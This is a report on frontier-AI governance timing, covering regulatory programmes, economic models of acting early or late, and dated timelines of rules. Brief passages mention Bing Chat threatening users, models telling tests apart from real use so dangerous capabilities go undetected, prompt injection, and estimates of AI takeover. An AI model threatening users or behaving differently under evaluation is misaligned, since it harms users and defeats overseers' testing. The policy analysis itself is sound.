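# Do governments respond to frontier AI in time? The evidence on responsible-AI programmes and on earlier action

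## What the programmes are and what "in time" means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. Governments have responded with risk frameworks, testing offices, agreements with the companies, public pledges and, in some places, laws. A responsible-AI programme is any such public measure that aims to make the development and use of AI safer or more accountable. People usually disagree about whether these programmes come soon enough and, more fundamentally, whether they change anything.

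### Frontier AI and the pacing problem

Researchers define frontier AI in several ways, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that some people dismiss the phrase as hype. The best-known official wording comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company promises from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. This definition is purely relative, so some model is always at the frontier, whether or not it is dangerous.

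An earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), defines the term by danger instead. The term there covers foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under this definition, a model can stop counting as frontier AI because society's defences have improved, even if the model itself has not changed.

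Lawmakers need a criterion that officials can check, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats models above that threshold as a subset of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the wider class of models that can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a GPAI model has "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold, on the ground that tools, permissions and operating environments also shift the boundary.

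The choice directly affects timing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computation while it answers, rather than while it trains. The report is a survey of the science, and more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to review it. A law with a threshold on training computation may therefore be out of date even while it is in force, because it misses models that lawmakers meant to catch.

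That is one instance of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. The phrase seems to have become common through Arizona State University, where an ethics centre funded a "Pacing Project" on the subject. The project led to a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, which is concerned with nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics as much as computing. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had made the same complaint in 1986. Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), credits a 2009 book by Larry Downes with the best statement of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

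Two mechanisms underlie the slogan. First, legislators often base a law on the technology or science of the day, which then changes. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not revise the rule until 1996. Second, the institutions themselves are slow. Legislatures return to a subject only when a crisis forces them to, agencies must produce more and more analysis to survive court review, and courts follow precedent by design.

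Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Policy Delphi (a survey that puts questions to experts in successive rounds) on European AI policy, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate over the next ten years. However, the percentages are consistent with a panel of only about 22 people, and the survey recorded expectations rather than measuring how far regulation lags. One respondent objected that the lag of regulation behind innovation is an old argument and "not universally true".

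### Five kinds of public measure

Guidance frameworks are the lightest kind of programme. The standard example is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops and several public drafts, and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework gives organisations a common procedure for finding and managing the risks of an AI system, but its use is voluntary, so any effect depends on organisations adopting it. A new government can also change it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice above the online text of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), and the revision is under way.

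Rules for government's own use of AI bind officials. In the United States, these rules are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires every agency to name a chief AI officer and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use by an agency could have significant effects. An agency must stop using any such system whose risk it cannot reduce. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a paper by legal scholars, classes this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures that an office can follow.

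Federal hiring gives the clearest example of how the high-impact test works in practice (MeriTalk, *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*). The personnel office generally does not count software that summarises job applications as high-impact if the responsible official reads the underlying records and reaches an independent judgement, but it does if the official merely approves the software's output. Felt and Pan (2026) write in *Governance of AI* that agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, 445 of them high-impact. OMB's memorandum does not set rules for private companies' AI or cover national security systems, so it affects a frontier developer mainly as a supplier to the government.

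A third kind of programme coordinates work between agencies. Knowledge of cyberattacks, pathogens and AI models is spread across different departments, and a coordinating body brings together the people who have it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, convenes the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI said in May 2026 that the taskforce's experts, who come from several agencies, take part in evaluations and comment on them. President Trump formed a newer and more senior body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its name follows a September 2026 order, reported in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

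Partnerships with companies are voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff examine models before public release. The companies often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, to show testers what the underlying model can do. Companies also contribute some of the computing time that academic researchers use in the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation began in 2024. Voluntary commitments such as the Seoul promises also count as partnerships, since a company that breaks one faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

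Binding law is the only one of the five that can penalise developers themselves. The EU AI Act, which applies in stages from 2025, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models are classed as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by June 2026. Felt and Pan describe the American arrangement as a patchwork of existing authorities, executive guidance, purchasing rules and voluntary standards, with state laws developing alongside it.

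### What the three main offices may do

Three public bodies do most of the official examination of frontier models, and their powers differ a good deal.

- CAISI may sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and help to write voluntary standards. It has no power to demand a model, license one or block a release.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, may test the models that developers agree to show it and publish what it finds. It has no statutory power to compel access or stop a release.
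- The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, may demand documents and evaluate GPAI models. On the strength of its work the Commission can order a provider to restrict or recall a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve models before release.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the mandate of the American office, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and took the name in that title in 2026. This report uses CAISI for all three. The office tests for danger, but its mandate also includes the unusual task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

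AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) compares CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. CAISI can test AI models but cannot prescribe standards. It also exists by a decision of the Commerce Department, which a later secretary could reverse. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the department by law to maintain a similar centre.

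### Three meanings of "in time"

A measure may take effect before a capability exists, before that capability is widely available, or before it causes serious harm. People who say governments are too late and people who say they are keeping up often have different deadlines in mind.

Officials who act before a capability exists must write rules for a model that nobody has seen. They face the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to steer by the time they are known. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

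Acting before a model is widely available requires less foresight, because the model already exists and people can test it. The developer can still add safeguards, limit access or withhold the model. Releasing an open-weight model largely ends that opportunity, because anyone can download its files and nobody can recall the copies.

Acting before serious harm is a less generous deadline than it sounds, because nobody knows the date until it has passed. Some harms are also diffuse or slow, so observers may disagree for years about whether the date has passed. Harm can also occur before a system is released. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A system in use inside a company can already leak, be stolen or act in ways its developer did not intend.

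CAISI's pre-release testing meets one deadline and misses another. Testers receive a model after its developer has trained it, which is too late to precede the capability, but before the public can use it, which is in time to precede wide availability. Whether the test precedes serious harm depends on what happens inside the company before release and on what the company does with the result, since the agreements provide only for voluntary improvements.

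Governance lag is the time between a capability or risk becoming known and a public measure that addresses it taking effect. An analyst who has chosen a deadline must still decide which events mark the start and end of that interval. Measured from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the lag is about two months if it ends with NIST's general framework and about twenty if it ends with NIST's generative AI supplement. The longer figure is probably fairer, because the framework came from a process that began well before ChatGPT and says much less about the particular risks of chatbots. But an analyst could defend the other figure, which is a year and a half shorter.

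### Why timing and effect need separate evidence

Whether a measure was timely and whether it worked are separate questions, and a favourable answer to one is weak evidence about the other. A framework can come out years before the danger it describes and change nothing, because no developer follows it. A law can come after the first injuries and still prevent most of the later ones. Pre-release tests can happen on schedule and still miss serious dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so that a dangerous capability could go undetected.

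Sometimes outsiders can tell when a government acted but cannot judge what it did. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. NIST's AI consortium, a partnership formed in 2024, had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, but NIST had released no records of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. More generally, Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because few organisations report incidents or monitor what happens after release.

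Evidence about timing comes first from dated timelines, which compare when capabilities arrived with when rules did. Formal models show, under stated assumptions, when acting early is better than waiting. Crisis exercises, in which officials respond to an invented emergency, give some idea of how fast a government could decide. The records of testing offices can show when an office gained access to a model and what it did with that access.

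Evidence of effect has to come from what developers and users do. Researchers score companies' conduct against their promises, compare behaviour before and after a rule, or follow a single release decision closely enough to see whether officials changed it. They can address the two questions together through counterfactual comparison, estimating what would have happened if a measure had come earlier, later or not at all. This method is the hardest to check because nobody can observe events that did not happen.

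## What formal models say about acting early or late

A formal model reduces an argument about timing to a few quantities and rules for how they interact, so a reader can see which assumption leads to which advice. Economists and game theorists have built several for AI, and their advice conflicts, in large part because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm. David Collingridge raised the problem of discovering harm long before anyone applied it to AI.

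### The dilemma of control

Collingridge set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was plain, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it had become slow and expensive.

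Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on technology policy constantly cite this dilemma but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work. Because he thought prediction hopeless, he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. He also advised them to keep several technical options open, and Genus and Stirling add that a system of many small units leaves more options than one that relies on a few very large ones. Frontier AI is close to the second kind, since a handful of companies build it with enormous amounts of computing power.

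Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that some prediction is unavoidable, but that some predictions are better informed than others. Someone forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 knew far more than someone forecasting the effects of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe than the slogan implies, because a government preparing for the next frontier model has at least seen the previous ones.

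### When a demand for evidence delays the evidence

Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's mainly in that a bad rule, as well as a technology, may become hard to change. Both dilemmas assume that evidence arrives with time. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that its arrival depends partly on policy, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, since a court may later read the document. A government that waits for proof of harm before requiring disclosure may therefore wait a long time.

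Casper and colleagues criticise a set of arguments about how much evidence AI policy needs, which became prominent in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of proof. Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research before anyone acted. The comparison shows that people have used the argument in bad faith, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. Casper and colleagues also warn against lumping its supporters together.

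Casper and colleagues base their case for acting on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures they must follow, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute to study the risks. California's SB 53, which came later, consists largely of process rules.

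Once the distinction is clear, the two camps disagree less, since a reporting duty is hardly "highly committal". The case is weaker on cost. Casper and colleagues call the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork "practically negligible", but they do not measure it. Critics also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of gathering evidence. That is a good answer as long as companies have to report the right information.

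### Learning by waiting

In the best-known economic model of the question, evidence comes only with the passage of time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector of their model economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, a disaster strikes at a random date, and from then on every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Some of these sectors cannot switch back. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

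Nobody knows at the outset whether the flaw exists. The probability that it does is μ, and if it does, the disaster arrives at a yearly rate λ. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) by Bayes's rule. Society learns the same amount whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should move a sector to the new technology when

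N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

This is the simplest case, in which the new technology suits all sectors equally well. N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and G and g are the rates at which those technologies improve. D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The left side is the extra output today. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster, which includes the forgone output of the old technology and the damage in every later year.

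Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in D. Sectors with a low D adopt first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Adoption also tends to speed up towards the end, because the worst damage the planner will accept varies roughly with 1/μ, which rises steeply once μ is small.

Surprisingly, faster growth can strengthen the case for delaying adoption. A faster-improving technology is worth more, which favours adopting it, but its potential damage also grows faster and keeps growing for as long as a sector cannot stop using it. As G approaches ρ, the last term in the formula becomes very large. A short delay loses little of the total benefit when most of that benefit lies far in the future.

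Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years before it strikes, damage of one to five times output, and a 50% chance of being stuck with the new technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Putting these values into the formula implies that no sector should adopt for about 18 years in the slower case. In the faster case, the first sectors should start after about nine years, but the most dangerous ones should join much later. Faster growth therefore slows only the later stages of adoption.

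These figures depend heavily on the inputs. The example starts with the two technologies equally productive, so early adopters take on risk for almost no gain in output. It also makes learning very slow, since 20 years without a disaster only lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 8%. If the expected wait for a disaster is 2.5 years instead of 20, with all else equal, full adoption in the 2.6% case comes at about year 13.

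Firms bear only part of the damage from a new technology, so they adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector would correct this, though a regulator would need very detailed information to set it. A cruder alternative is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Under either policy, the government is strict at first and relaxes as years pass without harm.

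### Learning by use

A technology's harms often become known only through its use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, traces Collingridge's dilemma to the fact that effects become evident as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reworked the adoption problem on the assumption that people learn about harms through use, and reached different recommendations.

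The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, causes a larger damage d. If it is harmful, society finds out during the first period with a probability equal to the share of possible uses in which it has adopted the technology, so it can learn of the harm only by adopting.

Suppose first that society can reverse its choice. Full adoption yields b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, society keeps the technology only if it proved harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the future. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently a slip, since the payoff formula just above it implies a plus.) Without learning, the cut-off would be lower, at b/d. When μ is between the two cut-offs, a planner should adopt the technology despite an expected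 loss in the first period, because adoption reveals whether it is harmful.

If society cannot reverse the choice, it must keep whatever it adopts in the first period, harmful or not. The table shows both cases for the invented values b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
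| 20% | Full | Full | About 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | About 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |

The prospect of learning more makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder when adoption is irreversible, but it is only a reason to adopt faster when adoption can be reversed.

Gans calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". Frontier AI involves both lab learning, through pre-release testing, and learning by use. Gans expects lab learning to work where the laboratory resembles the world, as with medicines and building codes, and to work badly where the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions use it. Gans's reversible case is a fair approximation for models that run on a company's own computers, which the company can withdraw, but not for open-weight models, which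 nobody can recall. Learning by use also requires society to be able to absorb a first period of harm, and people worried about catastrophe doubt that it can.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), a companion paper, models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful once people use it. In the model, liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance, because it makes developers and users take the possible harm into account without the government having to guess which version is dangerous. The main case caps the harm at twice the value of one step of technical improvement, which a company could probably pay. The result therefore gives little guidance about the worst risks, such as a pandemic, where a company could not pay for the damage.

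*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models waiting and use together. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. It may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and it either cares less than society about harm or gains more from success. The regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly what it wants, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator resets as information comes in. In the model, a company goes slower than the cap only when caution is worthwhile, so its choice to do so does not harm society.

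The speed limit is also the only one of these robust policies that a regulator would still want to follow after circumstances have changed, which matters because governments find it hard to commit to future policies. But the proof does not establish where the limit should be, and the model assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That judgement rests on how things turned out, so it does not settle whether the signatories were unreasonable given what anyone knew in 2023.

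### When developers race each other

In the models so far, the regulator faces one company or a set of independent sectors. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled rivals racing for supremacy in a field of AI. Each round of the race brings a modest income, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize. Developers who follow safety procedures pay for them and move at speed 1. Those who skip them move at a higher speed, s, but run a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out their gains. They may also be caught, which costs them the round's income. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the model tracks whether following or skipping safety procedures spreads.

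Han and colleagues distinguish an "early" regime from a "late" one by how soon somebody can win the prize, not by when the government acts. In the early regime, the race is short and the prize outweighs everything else. Two developers who are both careful or both careless split the prize, but the careless pair reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. Caution is therefore better for the pair when (1 − r)s < 1, or equivalently r > 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so caution spreads by itself only when the risk is higher, at r > 1 − 1/(3s).

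If skipping safety makes developers one and a half times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that developers are careful anyway, so a safety rule changes nothing. Below 0.33, the gain from speed outweighs the risk, and the rule makes developers worse off on average. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds, where all developers would gain from being careful but none are. This middle range widens with more competitors, because it takes only one careless developer to win the race. With enough competitors, no level of risk makes developers careful without regulation.

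In the late regime, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more than the prize does. Caution now spreads easily among developers. When the risk of a setback is fairly low, they may be more careful than is good for them as a group, and stricter monitoring makes this worse. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in that case.

That conclusion is open to some doubt because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also test a version in which competitors share the setback, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If a disaster would hurt them too, caution becomes worth enforcing at a risk below 0.33. A government also has to know r and s to tell which zone it is in, and it is unlikely to know either early in a race.

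### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no actual rule. Suppose that a government can adopt a rule now at a cost c. With probability p there is a harm of size L that only early action can prevent. The rule is well aimed with probability q, and a badly aimed rule prevents nothing. Acting early then pays, on average, when

q × p × L > c

Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 0.1, the loss, L, is 50, and the cost of the rule, c, is 3, with L and c in the same unit. If the rule is certain to be well aimed, it prevents an expected harm of 5, which exceeds its cost, so the government should act. If the chance that it is well aimed, q, is only 0.5, it prevents an expected harm of 2.5, and the government should not act. The break-even value of q is 0.6. Two officials who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about acting, because one is more confident that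 the rule is well aimed.

The inequality also shows why Casper and colleagues put process rules first. A reporting duty with a cost of 0.5 instead of 3 would be worth adopting if it had more than a one in ten chance of preventing the same harm. It might also raise q for the next rule.

Most governments can also act later. Suppose that a year of study would raise q from 0.8 to 1 without changing the cost of acting, and that a fraction f of the harm would still be preventable by then. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 5 − 3, or 1. Acting in a year is worth 5f − 3, which is more than 1 only if f is above 0.8. In general, waiting is better when f exceeds today's q divided by the later q. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly,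 and early action has extra value if learning is slow and tipping points are close.

The example leaves out some consequences of error. A badly aimed rule may do harm or be hard to repeal, as the 1958 American ban on cancer-causing food additives was. Either possibility raises the q a government needs.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Estimates of p for the gravest harms vary so widely that they support opposite decisions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026; a different economist from Gans) collects several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed. Another group of forecasters gives a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates cover somewhat different events, and none isolates the harm that only early action could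 prevent. In the example above, with q at 0.5, the break-even value of p is 12%. If these estimates were used as p, the rule would be worth adopting at either forecasting group's figure but not at the researchers' medians.

The evidence on L is no better, even for harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited.

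Nobody knows how much a delay would improve safety. Gan models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. In the numerical scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without safety research, so the research must halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan fitted that productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements because nobody has measured it.

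The adoption models also rely on guessed values. Acemoglu and Lensman chose, as reasonable guesses, a 50% chance that a sector would be unable to switch back and an expected wait of 20 years before disaster. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such values. Researchers could in principle study how quickly harms come to light and how often users manage to abandon an AI system, but the models do not use any such data.

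The chance that an early rule is well aimed, q, has received the least attention, and none of these models includes a term for it. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, by showing that a uniform tax can fail when the sectors that do the most social damage do not bear the most of it themselves. Otherwise, the modellers mostly assume that the regulator will hit its target once it decides to act.

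## Dates of capabilities and rules compared

The economic models take the speed of a government's response as an input. Analysts can try to measure that speed with a dated timeline, but the result depends heavily on which events they date. For the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, the lag ranges from 11 to 44 months depending only on which defensible end date they choose.

### Four dates for each risk

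Failure First, a research project on the safety of robots and other AI systems with bodies, records four dates for each risk:

- the day somebody first documented it in public, for example in a paper, a blog post or a security notice;
- the day non-binding guidance first acknowledged it;
- the day a legislature enacted a binding law that covers it;
- the day an enforcement body became able to act on it.

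The total lag runs from documentation to enforcement, and the dates in between help show which stages took longest. A long gap before any guidance suggests that officials had not noticed the risk. A long gap between a law and its enforcement more likely means that a regulator lacked staff or technical standards, or that lawmakers gave companies time to prepare.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text hidden in a web page or document overrides a model's instructions. The Failure First project dates documentation of the attack to September 2022 and the first guidance to 136 days later, when NIST published its risk framework, although that framework discusses attacks on AI only in general terms. The project dates binding law to February 2025, 873 days after documentation. As of March 2026, it had identified no regulator anywhere able to enforce a rule aimed at prompt injection.

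The first prohibitions in the EU AI Act began to apply in February 2025. The Act had entered into force six months earlier, on 1 August 2024, and an analyst who took the project's definition literally would use that date and get about 690 days. For EU law, a fifth date is therefore worth recording, the day companies must start to comply. It can fall well after enactment and well before anyone can punish a breach.

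The method also leaves open how much a government must do to end a lag. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, counts a response if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme to help people adjust, or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu wrote this test with robots and jobs in mind, but it also works for frontier AI, where it would exclude most voluntary pledges.

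### The record since ChatGPT

The table below counts time from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, also treats the end of 2022 as a turning point, after which governments moved from voluntary guidelines towards binding rules.

| Date | Government | Event | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without rules for general-purpose models | −19 |
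| July 2023 | US federal | Leading AI companies make voluntary pledges to the White House | 8 |
| August 2023 | China | Binding measures on generative AI services take effect | 8 |
| October 2023 | G7 and EU | The G7 publishes a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI | 11 |
| October 2023 | US federal | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 11 |
| August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force | 20 |
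| January 2025 | US federal | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | 26 |
| August 2025 | EU | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin | 32 |
| January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect | 37 |
| June 2026 | US federal | An executive order calls for a voluntary framework on access to models before release | 42 |
| July 2026 | EU | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems | 44 |
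| August 2026 | EU | The Commission's power to fine model providers begins | 44 |
| January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, is due to take effect | 49 |
| December 2027 | EU | Duties are due to begin for high-risk uses | 60 |
| August 2028 | EU | Duties are due to begin for high-risk products | 68 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI systems by their specific purpose and, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts, did not define general-purpose AI. Negotiators had to add rules for models such as GPT-4 to a text not designed for them, and were still arguing about those rules in the last weeks before the December 2023 deal.

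The 32 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of the model duties consisted of about 12 months of negotiation, eight months to finish the text and bring it into force, and a 12-month transition period set by the Act. Surprise at the technology can explain some of the negotiation time, but not the transition period, which lawmakers chose to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

Under the original timetable, given in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which allows fines on their providers, did not apply until August 2026, when the rest of the Act did. So a company could have broken a duty in September 2025 without risking a fine under Article 101 at the time. As enacted, the Act also gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply.

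The 2026 postponement concerns a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These systems include AI for listed uses, such as police assessments of whether someone will reoffend, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. The duties for listed uses were due in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively. According to the guide, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and created two new prohibitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

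*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered through repeated delays in implementing it. The dates support this view for high-risk systems, but not for the duties on frontier models, which began on the day the Act had set. The dates do not show whether enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, as Leicht also argues.

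White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than 39 months for the original Act. The EU can evidently legislate fast when the text is narrow and a deadline is close, although this amendment mainly gave companies more time.

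The US federal government narrowed its lag and then let it widen again. The pledges of July 2023 came within eight months of ChatGPT's release but would fail Liu's test because they created no enforceable obligation. Executive Order 14110 would pass the test, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counts it as binding because it required developers to report the computing power they used to train very large models. But Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the June 2026 order returned to a voluntary approach. An index that records only the date of the first rule would show a lag of 11 months for the US federal government and omit the revocation.

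State law came later and has so far remained in place. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release and five months after the EU's duties on AI models.

China responded quickly. Its internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. The binding measures took effect on 15 August, about eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator could move quickly partly because it can issue such measures without a legislative vote. By the time ChatGPT appeared, it had also set up a registry for recommendation algorithms and finished drafting rules on synthetic media. Much of what looks like a fast response to ChatGPT therefore extended existing regulation.

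### Lag in capability doublings

Thirty-two months would matter little for a technology that hardly changed in that time. One way to take account of the speed of AI is to divide the lag by the capability doubling time:

n = lag ÷ doubling time

The result, n, is the number of times the chosen measure of ability doubled while the rule was on its way.

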